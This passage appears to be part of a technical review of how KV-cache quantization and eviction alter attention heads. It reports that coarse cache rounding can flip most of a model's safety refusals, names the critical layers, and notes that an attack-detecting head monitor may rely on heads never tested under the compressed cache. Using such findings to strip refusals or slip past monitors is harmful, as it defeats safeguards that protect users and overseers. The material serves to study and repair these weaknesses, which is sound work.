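The quantizer used for the table gives each token a single scale for all key channels in a layer, which Liu and colleagues had found unsuitable for keys. When Xu and colleagues used KIVI's scales instead, Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits fell from 90.3 to 13.8 percent, and Mistral's from 15.2 to 9.5 percent. At 2 bits, Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 2.9 percent. Much of the collapse therefore comes from the choice of scale, and a figure for "4-bit cache quantization" means little unless that choice is also reported.

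When the rounding happens may also matter. All 465 of Qwen's flipped answers differed from the 16-bit answer at the very first token, so rounding must already have affected the model while it read the prompt. An engine that keeps the keys exact during that stage, as KIVI does, would avoid this. Mistral's flipped answers first differed at the eighth token on average, so exact keys during the prompt would protect them less.

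### Qwen2.5-7B under FP8

With simulated 8-bit integers, no model in the study had a flip rate above 3.2 percent on AdvBench, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.2 percent. But Xu and colleagues also served Qwen in vLLM with real FP8 formats and tested it on 100 AdvBench requests, 99 of which it refused at 16 bits. With the coarser E5M2 format, it answered 30 of those 99 (30.3 percent). With E4M3, vLLM's usual FP8 format, it answered seven (7.1 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 13.9).

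The interval for E4M3 is wide because the sample is small, and the result covers only one model, the same one NVIDIA's warning about the last layer's cache concerns. Xu and colleagues found a matching weakness when they rounded one layer of Qwen at a time to 3 bits and left the others at 16. Rounding layer 0 flipped 82.9 percent of the AdvBench refusals, and rounding the last layer flipped 56.3 percent. Rounding any other layer flipped at most 2 percent. The test used a coarser format than FP8, but it supports NVIDIA's diagnosis and suggests that protecting the last layer alone may not be enough.

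Instruction following was more fragile than refusal in this model. The share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen met every requirement fell from 69.5 percent at 16 bits to 59.9 percent with simulated 8-bit integers and 16.8 percent at 6 bits. A second 16-bit run in another session scored 64.0 percent, so differences between sessions could account for part of the drop at 8 bits, but they are too small to explain the drop at 6 bits.

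### The per-channel diagnostic

Xu and colleagues propose a test that predicts which repair will restore a model's refusals. It starts with the layer scan described above and picks the layer whose rounding flips the most refusals, the critical layer. It then rounds that layer in two ways, with one scale for all its channels and with a separate scale for each channel. The per-channel reduction (PCR) is the share of flips that separate scales prevent:

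$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with per-channel scales}}{\text{flip rate with one shared scale}} .$$

Mistral-7B's critical layer is layer 3. On the paper's own prompts, a shared scale flipped 34.2 percent of refusals and separate scales flipped 7.9 percent, so PCR is 1 − 7.9/34.2 = 76.9 percent.

They distinguish three failure modes:

- **Outlier-crushes-safety:** The channels that matter for refusal have ordinary values and lose their resolution to a few very large ones. Separate scales fix this, so PCR is high.
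- **Outlier-as-safety:** The channels that matter are themselves the large ones. The shared scale already fits them, so separate scales hardly help, PCR is low, and the layer needs more bits.
- **Multi-layer dilution:** Many layers each contribute some damage, so repairing one isn't enough, whatever its PCR.

The link between PCR and channel size follows from how rounding works. A channel's squared error grows with the square of the step, and the step grows with the range that the scale covers. Suppose the largest channel has range $R$ and a channel that matters for refusal has range $R_c$. Separate scales then remove a share $1 - R_c^2/R^2$ of the second channel's squared error. With $R = 40$, that share is 99.75 percent if $R_c = 2$ but only 19 percent if $R_c = 36$. This calculation covers only rounding error, and whether refusals respond in proportion has to be tested.

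No tested model clearly shows the second failure mode. Xu and colleagues call PCR low when it is below 30 percent, but the lowest value in their main results is 50 percent, for Yi-1.5-9B. Qwen2.5-7B, at 54.5 percent, is an intermediate case.

One type of repair gives each block of 64 consecutive channels its own scale, which makes the cache about 3 percent larger. The other keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. For Qwen at 4 bits, keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits cut the flip rate from 90.3 to 1.9 percent, preventing 97.8 percent of flips, and increased cache memory by 7 percent.

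| Model and cache precision | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | layers 0–1 at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | block scales | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | block scales | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | block scales | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |

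The repairs work well where refusals had collapsed. Phi's repair uses 47 percent more cache memory, which cancels much of the memory saving. Mistral still loses 7.3 percent of its refusals, possibly because many layers are involved.

The diagnostic is less reliable than the repairs. Xu and colleagues recommend computing PCR from 20 prompts. When they drew 1,000 random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts, the middle 90 percent of the estimates for Mistral ran from 0 to 100 percent. They advise using more prompts when this range crosses a decision boundary.

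The choice of benchmark can also change the diagnosis. On the full AdvBench set, Qwen's PCR is 74.2 percent and Mistral's is 64.4 percent, so each model crosses the 70 percent line that separates high PCR from moderate. By the rule in the main text, a model with high PCR and few sensitive layers needs only block scales. Qwen meets both conditions on AdvBench, but block scales left its flip rate at 88.2 percent. The layer scan was a better guide because it pointed to layer 0 on both sets of prompts.

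### How channels and layers map onto heads

Rounding layer 0 in Qwen can disrupt almost anything the model does, because every later layer builds on its output. The layer scan counts only refusals, so it can't separate damage to refusal from general damage, and it doesn't show that refusal is located in layer 0. The last layer is easier to interpret because its errors can't pass through any other layer. Rounding it alone flips more than half of the refusals, so intact earlier layers don't guarantee the right first word.

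Xu and colleagues compared rounding only the keys with rounding both keys and values in nine models. In eight of them, rounding only the keys caused 76 to 102 percent as much damage as rounding both. This suggests that refusals fail mainly because heads attend to the wrong tokens, and less because the content they copy is inaccurate. But the keys had 4 to 87 times the squared rounding error of the values, so the result doesn't show that refusal is more sensitive to errors in keys than to errors of the same size in values.

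Xu and colleagues also measured the rounding error along the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. At the critical layer, it was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral. But the total error was about 4.5 times as large, so most of the difference reflects more error overall. The refusal direction is in the residual stream, while the error is in the cached keys and values, which have fewer dimensions. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they matched the two.

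The channel results could have implications for heads that Xu and colleagues don't draw. In Mistral-Small-24B, the layer they tested has 1,024 key channels, made up of 128 consecutive channels for each of its eight KV heads. When all 1,024 share a scale, a very large channel in one head's keys also makes the rounding coarser for the other seven heads' keys, so a head that helps the model refuse could fail because of an outlier in another head. Scales for blocks of 64 channels give every KV head two scales of its own, which would prevent this and may be part of why that repair works. Rounding one block of 128 channels at a time would show which KV heads the refusals depend on, though several query heads would still share each block.

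## How can one test a finding under the serving cache?

The experiments that show what a head does on the full cache can also run on a compressed one. The hard part is copying the served model closely enough, since small choices in the setup can decide whether the model works at all. A test takes five steps:

1. Restate the finding as a head, the position it reads and the generation step at which it reads it.
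2. Copy the serving configuration.
3. Log which positions survive in each KV head, and compute the missed mass.
4. Repeat the original causal test on the compressed cache.
5. Compare the result with the full cache and with random eviction at the same budget.

A quantized cache keeps every position, so in step 3 the researcher instead compares the attention weights from exact keys with those from rounded keys. Step 5 needs no random eviction. Rounding one layer at a time, as in the per-channel diagnostic for refusals, can show which layer the damage starts in.

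### Stating the finding

Suppose a researcher believes that head 13 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B retrieves numbers from the prompt. The researcher can make this testable by specifying a token and a moment. For example, when the model writes the safe code, the head puts its largest attention weight on "4719", token 212 of the prompt, and ablating the head lowers the logit of "4719". Counting from zero, head 13 shares KV head 3 with heads 12, 14 and 15, so the claim depends on whether KV head 3 still holds the key and value for token 212.

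Whether eviction can affect a finding depends on the generation step at which the finding is measured. SnapKV leaves the first output token unchanged, and the Mary-and-John experiments on GPT-2 small measure that token, so under SnapKV they would give the full-cache result at any budget. The researcher has to measure the output at a later step, for instance by making the model begin its answer with "The drink went to" before it writes the name.

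The prompt also has to exceed the cache budget, and that study's dozen-word sentences wouldn't. Adding filler text solves this, but longer prompts may involve other heads. The researcher should repeat the full-cache experiment on the padded prompts before compressing anything. If the finding disappears in that experiment, compression didn't cause the loss.

### Positions after eviction

The name of an eviction rule doesn't specify most of the settings a test has to copy: the cache budget, whether that budget applies to each KV head or to the whole cache, when the engine evicts tokens, which tokens it always keeps, and which positions it assigns to the remaining tokens.

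Positions matter because most current open models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The match score therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens. After eviction, the engine can keep the remaining tokens at their original positions or renumber them by their slots in the smaller cache. Kolawole and Smith (2026) call these the logical and rewound conventions in *EpiKV*. Suppose the cache holds 512 tokens and one of them comes from 2,900 tokens back. Its score reflects a distance of 2,900 under the logical convention, but at most about 500 under the rewound one.

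Kolawole and Smith ran H2O under both conventions on 100 MATH-500 problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. Answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

| Tokens kept | Share of the longest answers | Solved, rewound | Solved, logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6% | 1% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 13% | 5% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 25% | 49% | 78% |
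| 4,096 | 50% | 67% | 75% |

With rewound positions and 512 tokens, all 100 answers ran to the length limit. With 1,024 tokens, 93 were empty. The two columns come from different platforms, so the comparison isn't paired, but a change of platform can't plausibly explain a gap of 60 points. When Kolawole and Smith ran several rules on two combinations of hardware and software, with 1,024 tokens kept, H2O solved 72 problems on one and 75 on the other, and no rule's result differed by more than six problems between the two.

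Several public implementations, including StreamingLLM's, renumber positions, so renumbering isn't simply a mistake. A researcher has to find out what the operator's engine does and copy that.

### Tokens the engine always keeps

The choice of protected tokens can matter as much. Garcia tested seven policies on question-answering prompts of about 1,900 tokens, and all seven collapsed until the cache had space reserved for both ends of the prompt. Without it, LRU, H2O, SnapKV and StreamingLLM had F1 scores (word overlap with the reference answer) of at most 0.038 on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.315 when the cache had room for the whole prompt. Raising the cache budget from 7 to 27 percent of the prompt didn't help. With a 256-token cache, reserving the space brought all seven policies to between 79 and 92 percent of the uncompressed score.

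A pilot on 30 prompts suggests why. The first token received about 75 percent of the attention to the start of the prompt, while the other tokens near the ends received about 0.41 times what an even spread would give them. Rules that rank tokens by attention therefore keep the sink and drop the tokens that mark where the instructions and the question begin and end. Protection helps less on very long prompts. In a needle test with 64,000 tokens, where the cache kept 4,096 (6 percent), protection raised H2O from zero to only 7.8 percent of the full-cache score.

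The collapse also depends on Garcia's test program, which gives all heads and layers one shared budget and cuts the cache again every eight steps. Garcia notes that this differs from production serving. In Kang and Yoo's tests, SnapKV with its usual observation window and per-head selection scored 40.0 on LongBench with Qwen2.5-7B and 128 tokens per head, against 45.5 with the full cache. SnapKV therefore failed completely in Garcia's tests but had a moderate loss in Kang and Yoo's, though the prompts and scoring also differed.

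The name "H2O" is just as ambiguous. Kolawole and Smith's version always keeps the first four tokens, plus up to 128 recent ones. They report that the test program for another method, LongFlow, gives H2O a recent window of half the budget. They also report that it penalizes repetition for every method, which suppresses the loops that eviction causes. Garcia checked the reference code of H2O, SnapKV and two other methods and found no rule that protects the first tokens by position.

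A head-level test can wrongly suggest that a finding fails under the serving cache. If the compressed model only repeats itself, every head seems to have lost its function. So the researcher should first check that the compressed model does the task about as well as it does for the operator's users.

### Recovering the attention weights

Each time the engine evicts, the researcher saves the original positions of the kept tokens for every layer and KV head. The researcher can then check whether KV head 3 in layer 16 still holds token 212 when the model writes the code. Computing missed mass also requires the attention weights from the full-cache run. Both runs have to process the same text, which the researcher can ensure by feeding the full-cache answer token by token into the run with eviction. Otherwise, once one word differs, the queries come from different texts.

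Engines such as vLLM and SGLang don't output these attention weights. Blum, Silberstein and David explain in *OrigaMI* (2026) that the engines use FlashAttention, a kernel that fuses the steps of attention into one GPU program. The kernel loads a block of keys into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, computes their scores and adds the weighted values to a running output. It also keeps a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax. The final divisor is known only after the last block, and by then the kernel has discarded the earlier scores.

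Switching to a kernel that returns the attention weights takes a lot of memory. Kolawole and Smith found that, with such a kernel, a single pass over 8,192 prompt tokens exhausted an 80 GB GPU, whereas FlashAttention could process 65,536. One head's weights for 8,192 tokens make up 67 million numbers, so at 2 bytes each, the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama would need 137 GB. The queries and keys of one head for the same text take about 4 MB. It therefore takes far less memory to capture the queries, keys and values of the few heads in question and recompute the weights afterwards.

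Kang and Yoo obtained their missed-mass figures this way, capturing all three after the rotary step. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, use a similar calculation to choose which tokens to evict. They hold the full-cache queries, keys and values fixed, delete some entries and rescale the remaining weights so they add up to one.

This frozen calculation isolates the direct effect of a set of deletions on one head. It leaves out changes in the head's query caused by damage in earlier layers. To include those changes, a researcher can run the compressed model and capture the head's actual query. The difference between the two results measures the indirect damage.

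Ananthanarayanan and colleagues distinguish three things that a benchmark score combines: whether information is still in the cache, whether attention can reach it, and whether the model uses it. The log of surviving tokens shows whether a token is still in the cache, and the recomputed attention weights show whether the head attends to it. Only a causal test shows whether the answer depends on it.

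### Tools that run inside an engine

Interpretability tools used to run mostly outside serving engines. Several now work inside vLLM, but only some of them give access to individual heads. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in that saves the queries and keys of chosen heads and recomputes their attention afterwards. In its example, a monitor uses 41 heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B model and flags a prompt as a possible attack when these heads attend too little to the developer's instruction. The step that identifies such heads doesn't require vLLM, so a monitor of this kind can rely on heads that were found on a full cache and never tested in the served model.

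Where a tool gets its keys also matters. The example code for vLLM Hook appears to take them as they enter the attention module, before the engine stores them. Attention recomputed from those keys would not reflect rounding in the cache and would still include tokens that an eviction rule had deleted. Glassbox, a plugin that vLLM (2026) presented on its project blog, reads the keys from the engine's cache, so it uses the same stored entries as the heads. But it reports summaries, such as how strongly a head's scores follow one dominant pattern, and a researcher would have to add code to calculate individual weights.

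FlashInspect, the kernel that Blum and colleagues built for vLLM, exports attention weights above a threshold during the normal attention pass. Each new block of keys can only add to the softmax sum, so a token's provisional weight can only fall as the pass continues. FlashInspect can therefore safely drop a token as soon as its weight is below the threshold. The exported weights are enough to check whether a retrieval head attends to its target. They are less suited to measuring missed mass, because the many small weights appear only as an unexplained remainder. *DMI* also captures attention patterns and parts of the KV cache in vLLM, according to its documentation.

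Other tools work on whole layers. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-Lens* records and changes the residual stream, and according to its documentation, other kinds of access require editing the source code. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) captures each attention layer's output, which combines the layer's heads, when a model runs across several GPUs. vLLM itself has been able to export hidden states since version 0.18.0, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*.

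Individual heads can still be tested using hidden states. Kolawole and Smith take the hidden state that enters a layer, apply the layer's normalization, query matrix and rotation, and multiply the result by the cached keys. This recovers the head's attention to the surviving tokens without the attention matrix.

None of this performs the eviction. Kolawole and Smith point out that rules based on attention weights can't run in vLLM without a modified kernel, so tests of H2O or SnapKV mostly run in research code. Their own rule doesn't need attention weights, so they could test it in both settings. With that rule, the model solved 75 of 100 problems in vLLM and 76 in their research code, whether the cache kept 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Research code can therefore reproduce an engine's accuracy, although this test covered only one rule and didn't examine individual heads.

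When the engine evicts tokens, a researcher can log which positions survive and run the causal test in separate research code. That code masks each evicted token before the softmax, from the step at which the engine deleted it. If the engine keeps the surviving tokens at their original positions, masking gives the same head outputs as eviction, apart from rounding.

### What a weaker ablation effect means

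In an invented example, a researcher measures how much a model prefers the right name over a wrong one, as a difference in logits, and then ablates a group of name-copying heads.

| | Before ablation | After ablation | Removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 (80%) |
| Compressed cache | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 (40%) |

On these prompts and with this cache, the heads still contribute to the preference for the right name but no longer account for most of it, so the full-cache claim doesn't carry over. Without the heads, the preference is 0.9 with this cache and 0.6 with the full cache. The difference could mean that other parts of the model compensate more, or that eviction weakened heads that reduce the preference for the right name. The ablation can't distinguish these explanations.

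An average effect of 0.6 logits also doesn't show that the heads work less well on every prompt. If their KV heads kept the name in a quarter of the prompts, and ablation removed 2.4 logits in those prompts and nothing in the rest, the average would also be 0.6. The researcher can check this by using the log of surviving positions to separate the prompts where the name was kept from those where it was evicted. If the effect is 2.4 logits in the first group and zero in the second, the heads still work whenever they can read the name, and the finding needs only that condition added.

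A report of such a test should give the effect of ablation both in logits and as a percentage of the model's preference. If the compressed model's preference had fallen to 0.75 logits and ablation had removed 0.6, the share would still be 80 percent, even though the heads' effect had shrunk to a quarter of its original size.

Mean ablation should use the head's average output computed with the compressed cache. An average from full-cache runs may be a value the head never produces in the served model, for instance because its attention sink is no longer in the cache.

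### The trap in patching

Activation patching compares two runs that should differ only in the altered part of the prompt. Eviction breaks this assumption because rules such as H2O and SnapKV choose tokens by their content. Two prompts that differ in one number can keep different tokens in every KV head, and the patching result then includes the effect of this difference too.

In another invented example, the clean prompt gives the safe code as 4719 and the altered prompt gives it as 8305. One head contributes 1 logit towards the number it reads, and all other heads together contribute 2. In the clean run, the logit for 4719 is therefore 3 higher than the logit for 8305. The researcher copies the head's output from the clean run into the altered run and reports how much of the gap between the runs this closes. The example assumes that the contributions add up and that nothing compensates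 for the copied output.

| Where the altered run keeps the number | Preference for 4719 in the altered run | Shift from the patch | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all KV heads | −3 | 2 | 33% |
| In all except the one this head reads | −2 | 1 | 20% |
| Only in the one this head reads | −1 | 2 | 50% |

The head does the same thing in the clean run each time, but its apparent importance varies from 20 to 50 percent depending on what the engine evicted from the other run's cache.

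The researcher can record which positions the cache keeps in the clean run and keep the same positions in the altered run. Patching then shows what information the head's output carries when those tokens are available. But the altered prompt might never produce this cache in service, so a careful researcher would also repeat the experiment with the positions kept in the altered run. Alternatively, the researcher can let each run evict by its own scores, which shows how the served model responds to the altered prompt, including changes in what it keeps. Either choice can be right, and researchers should report which one they made.

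Patching or ablating a head while the model is still reading the prompt can also change which tokens SnapKV keeps in later layers, because those layers compute different attention. Many programs store the compressed cache as a shorter list, so slot 57 may hold token 212 in one run and token 340 in another. Code that patches "position 57" would then swap unrelated tokens without raising an error.

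StreamingLLM avoids the problem for prompts of equal length because it chooses which tokens to keep by position alone. Quantization has a milder version of the problem. Under KIVI, changing one token can alter the rounding of the other 31 keys in its group.

### Choosing the controls

Comparing the result with the full cache measures how much the finding has changed, and comparing it with random eviction tests whether the rule's choice of tokens caused the change. In the ablation example, if random eviction at the same budget also left the heads with an effect of 0.6 logits, the rule would be no better than chance at keeping the tokens these heads use. If random eviction left an effect of 1.8 logits, the rule would be systematically discarding those tokens.

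The random control has to match the eviction rule in its protected tokens, timing and positions, and in whether tokens are chosen separately for each KV head. Wang and colleagues kept the whole prompt when they evicted reasoning tokens at random. If the head being tested attends to a prompt token, doing the same would guarantee that the token survives, and the control would be worthless. Random eviction also needs several seeds, since one draw may keep the important token by chance.

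Comparisons should run prompt by prompt on one platform. Kolawole and Smith tested RaaS, a rule that keeps the tokens that recent queries attended to, on 495 problems with a 1,024-token cache. The model got 149 wrong with RaaS and 149 wrong with the full cache, but 42 problems were right only with RaaS and another 42 only with the full cache. Most of these results differed because the model got stuck in a loop in one run but not the other. An average over prompts could likewise hide a change in which prompts a head works on.

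Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. In Kang and Yoo's tests on 3,750 LongBench examples, the uncertainty was about ±1.1 points for a single score but about ±0.3 points for the difference between two methods on the same examples.

A single logit difference can stay constant while the rest of the prediction changes. Hwang and colleagues compare the full next-token distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

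$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the full-cache model gives token $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability with the compressed cache. The divergence is zero only if $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are equal for every token. If the full-cache model gives one token 90 percent and another 10 percent, and the compressed model gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.37. A low divergence alongside a large change in the ablation result would mean that the model reaches nearly the same prediction while relying less on the heads under study.

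## Can a cache be compressed without changing what the heads do?

Some recent methods try to make the compressed model behave like the full-cache model, which might keep more findings intact. They differ in whether they try to preserve the model's predictions, each head's output, or each head's attention pattern. If a head's attention pattern and the values it reads stay the same, so does its output, and if every head's output stays the same, so do the predictions. The reverse doesn't hold, because different head outputs can produce the same prediction, and different attention patterns can produce the same head output.

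Deleting tokens from the cache always changes the attention pattern, because the softmax gives every cached token some weight. The methods below are designed to preserve predictions or outputs instead.

### Choosing tokens by their effect on predictions

Hwang and colleagues choose which tokens to evict by estimating how much deleting each one would change the next-token probabilities. They use the frozen calculation described earlier to find the change in each head's output when the engine deletes a token. They sum these changes over all heads and layers, convert the total into a change in logits, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full-cache prediction at a few recent positions, four by default. The method leaves the remaining keys and values unchanged and removes the same tokens from every KV head in a layer.

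When the method kept 10 percent of the prompt's cache entries, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.8 on LongBench, compared with 29.5 with SnapKV and 47.3 with the full cache. On 16,000-token prompts from RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and aggregation tasks, it scored 52.5, compared with 28.8 with SnapKV and 75.0 with the full cache. The method therefore preserves behaviour much better than SnapKV at this budget, but not completely. Hwang and colleagues also don't guarantee that the method will preserve behaviour on later text, whose queries may need tokens that the recent positions didn't.

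Adding up the changes hides what individual heads do. Suppose evicting a token lowers one head's contribution to the correct name's logit by 1 and raises another head's by 1. The estimated prediction stays the same, so the token looks safe to evict, although both heads now behave differently. The estimate also leaves out how later layers respond. If a head works by changing what a later head attends to, the tokens the earlier head reads may look unimportant. Both points follow from the formula, and Hwang and colleagues didn't test them on heads with known functions.

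Their check of the estimate shows that a large error in the heads' output is only a moderate sign that the prediction will change. They compared several scores with the true divergence in predictions, measured by running the model with the evicted tokens masked. The rank correlation with that divergence was 0.77 for their full estimate, 0.67 for a simpler version that scores each eviction separately, and 0.53 for a score based on the error in the attention output.

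### Matching a head's output with different tokens

*The KV-Surgeon* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2026) compresses the cache while keeping each head's outputs nearly the same. The model first generates a discussion of the document with the full cache, while the method records each head's queries. The method then searches for a smaller cache that gives the head nearly the same outputs on those queries. Each surviving token keeps its original key but gets a new value and a multiplier that scales its attention weight before normalization. Compression takes about two and a half minutes, so the method suits documents that users will ask about many times.

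The method deletes entries in blocks and adjusts the remaining entries after each block to compensate. It chooses which entries to delete next by the error that would remain after the adjustment. It can delete even a token that contributes heavily to a head's output if other entries can take over that contribution.

Keeping 2 percent of the cache, Wagner and colleagues' method averaged 65.1 percent accuracy across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Attention matching, the best earlier method that uses similar compute, averaged 62.0 percent, and the full cache averaged 74.0 percent. When they switched off the adjustments between deletions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set fell from 66.9 to 63.9 percent.

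An invented example shows how compression can affect a claim about a head. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the start marker, 0.30 on "4719" and 0.10 on "is". In the direction that raises the logit of "4719", that token's value is 10 and the other two are 0. The compressed cache keeps only the start marker and "is". The refit gives "is" a multiplier of 4 and a value of 7.5.

| | Full cache | "4719" evicted | "4719" evicted, "is" refitted |
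|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the start marker | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.60 |
| Weight on "4719" | 0.30 | – | – |
| Weight on "is" | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.40 |
| Value of "is" | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Output towards "4719" | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

In the refitted cache, the head still raises the logit of "4719" exactly as strongly as before. It no longer attends to the number, because the number is gone from the cache. The claim that the head copies whatever it attends to also fails, since it now attends to "is" and writes "4719".

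The match also depends on the query. Suppose a follow-up question gives full-cache weights of 0.80 on the start marker, 0.05 on "4719" and 0.15 on "is", for an output of 0.5. In the refitted cache, the multiplier raises the weight of "is" to 0.43 after normalization, and the output rises to 3.2. The head then strongly promotes a number that the question doesn't require. This refit used a single query, whereas KV-Surgeon fits many recorded queries together. Such errors should therefore be smaller for questions that resemble the recorded ones, but the fit doesn't constrain the head's output for other questions.

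KV-Surgeon refits only some heads. If a head keeps a relatively large share of its entries, the method leaves their values and weights unchanged, so that head undergoes ordinary eviction with a different rule for choosing tokens. A researcher studying a particular head has to check whether it was refit.

### Adding back the omitted attention

ResKV (Zhan and colleagues) also tries to match the head's full-cache output, but leaves the selected tokens unchanged. It groups the evicted tokens by key similarity and stores one average key and value per group. Each average counts once per group member, like RazorAttention's compensation token, and competes in the same softmax as the ordinary tokens. The averages take up to a fifth of the budget. For each KV head, ResKV checks on 32 held-out queries from the end of the prompt whether the averages bring the output closer to the full-cache output.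 If they don't reduce the error by more than 1 percent, the head's whole budget goes to ordinary tokens.

With budgets of 10 to 40 percent of the cache, ResKV raised scores by an average of 1.02 points on LongBench and 3.38 on RULER. When SnapKV chose the tokens and 10 percent of the cache was kept, ResKV raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench score from 44.59 to 45.66, compared with 48.93 for the full cache. Kang and Yoo's similar repair lowered scores, but they used much smaller budgets and their method lacked ResKV's check for each head.

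The averages can bring the weights of surviving tokens closer to their full-cache values. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on a surviving target and 0.40 on evicted tokens, eviction alone raises the target's weight to 0.50. If the averages receive the full 0.40, the target's weight returns to 0.30.

Retrieval heads probably benefit least from ResKV, because its gate reduces the influence of the averages when a head's attention to the surviving tokens is already concentrated. In the example, the target's weight would be 0.375 with the gate at one half, but would stay close to 0.50 with the gate near zero. The gate depends on the largest weight, whichever token receives it, so a head that attends mostly to the sink also counts as concentrated. For such heads, ResKV behaves much like plain eviction.

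### Repairs outside the heads

*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compensates for compression by changing the feed-forward networks, which follow the attention heads in each layer. The method runs text derived from a document through the model twice, once with the full cache and once with a compressed one. It then calculates a change to each feed-forward network's output weights that brings the layer's total output closer to its output with the full cache. The heads still read the compressed cache, and their weights don't change.

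The gains were largest when 2 to 10 percent of the cache was kept. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the patched model reached up to 73 percent of its full-cache accuracy with no cache for the passage. No head could read the passage in that test, so any claim that a head fetches the answer from it would be false, even when the model answered correctly.

A patch also works best with the compressed cache it was built for. Lee and colleagues randomly split a fifth of each passage's cache into two halves and built a patch for each. With the first half, the model scored 55.0 without a patch, 85.4 with that half's patch, and 65.6 with the other half's patch. The heads' contribution to an answer could therefore vary with the document and the tokens the engine keeps.

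*RestoreKV* (2026) describes a way to add information to the cache instead of the weights. Before eviction, the engine switches on small trained adjustments to the model's weights and runs eight extra tokens that attend to the full cache. This pass adds eight entries to every KV head, which count towards the cache budget. The engine then switches the adjustments off, evicts tokens by an existing rule, and answers with the original model. Training minimizes the difference between the model's answer probabilities with the compressed cache and with the full cache.

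On Qwen3-4B with 5 percent of the cache kept, the method raised the score on 4,000-token RULER prompts from 38.2 to 73.2. The experiments also measured attention, which the other methods' main results don't include. With the full cache, the last token of the question put 2.73 percent of its attention on context tokens other than the sink. Eviction cut this to 0.56 percent, and the new entries raised it to 1.30 percent, recovering about a third of the loss. These figures are averages over layers, so they don't show whether any particular head attends to the same tokens as before.

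The new entries do more than carry facts from evicted tokens. The score still reached 64.4 when the extra tokens could read only what remained in the cache after eviction, so most of the gain doesn't require access to the evicted tokens. The new entries may help heads use the remaining tokens, which would change how those heads work, but the experiments don't test this.

### Training the model to need fewer entries

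KV-CAT changes the model itself. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility*, continued training two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 5.24 billion tokens. During training, small added networks hide part of the cache, and the model learns to make the same predictions with the reduced cache as with the full one. The model also keeps training on ordinary text with the full cache. After training, the added networks are no longer used, and an existing method compresses the cache.

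The motivation is a proof that, for almost any function of a text, one transformer can compute it with a cache that compresses to a single entry, while another with the same architecture computes the same function but fails if its cache is compressed at all.

One illustration is a model that reports how often each letter occurs by attending equally to every token. After 999 letters, a new letter gets a weight of one thousandth. If a single entry replaces the first 999, the new letter's weight rises to one half and the reported frequencies are wrong. Another implementation tracks the text's length, so its feed-forward network can correct the scale.

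With half the cache kept, the 1.5B model found a planted passkey in 49 percent of trials before KV-CAT training and 67 percent after. With 5 to 20 percent kept, the success rates before and after training differed by at most one percentage point. With the full cache, the model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice sets fell only slightly after training, from 60.6 to 60.1 percent.

That stability doesn't show that the heads kept their functions. The training changed all the weights and pushed the model to rely on fewer cache entries, which could move a function from one head to another. Gelberg and colleagues also trained the reduced-cache predictions to match those of the model as it changed, not those of the original model, so even the full-cache predictions can drift from the original's.

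### Which findings remain usable

None of the main experiments on these methods repeats an ablation or patching test on a head with a known function, so the table's entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What changes | What it aims to match | Claim about where a head attends | Claim about what a head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-preserving eviction | which tokens survive | predictions | usable if the token survives, but weights grow | usable if the token survives, but strength may change |
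| ResKV | which tokens survive, plus averaged entries | head outputs | usable if the token survives, with weights often closer to the original | usable if the token survives |
| KV-Surgeon | tokens, values and attention weights | head outputs | needs a new test | likely to hold for queries like the recorded ones |
| RestoreKV | which tokens survive, plus eight generated entries | predictions | needs a new test | needs a new test |
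| PatchKV | feed-forward weights, on top of a compressed cache | layer outputs | depends on the cache underneath | depends on the cache underneath |
| KV-CAT | all the model's weights | predictions | needs a new analysis | needs a new analysis |

Behaviour-preserving eviction and ResKV disturb head-level findings least, because the model's weights and the surviving tokens' keys and values stay the same. A researcher can apply the five-step test described earlier to both. Under RestoreKV, the researcher should also measure how much of the head's attention goes to the generated entries. If the share is small, the case is close to plain eviction. If it is large, the attention pattern no longer shows where the information came from, because a generated entry can combine content from the whole context.

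PatchKV leaves the heads' matrices unchanged but can make a head unnecessary by supplying the same answer through the feed-forward network, so ablation results from the unpatched model don't carry over. Each document also has its own patch, so a test on one document may not hold for the next. With KV-CAT, researchers first have to repeat the original analysis on the retrained model with the full cache. Otherwise, if a head lost its function during retraining, they would wrongly attribute the loss to cache compression.
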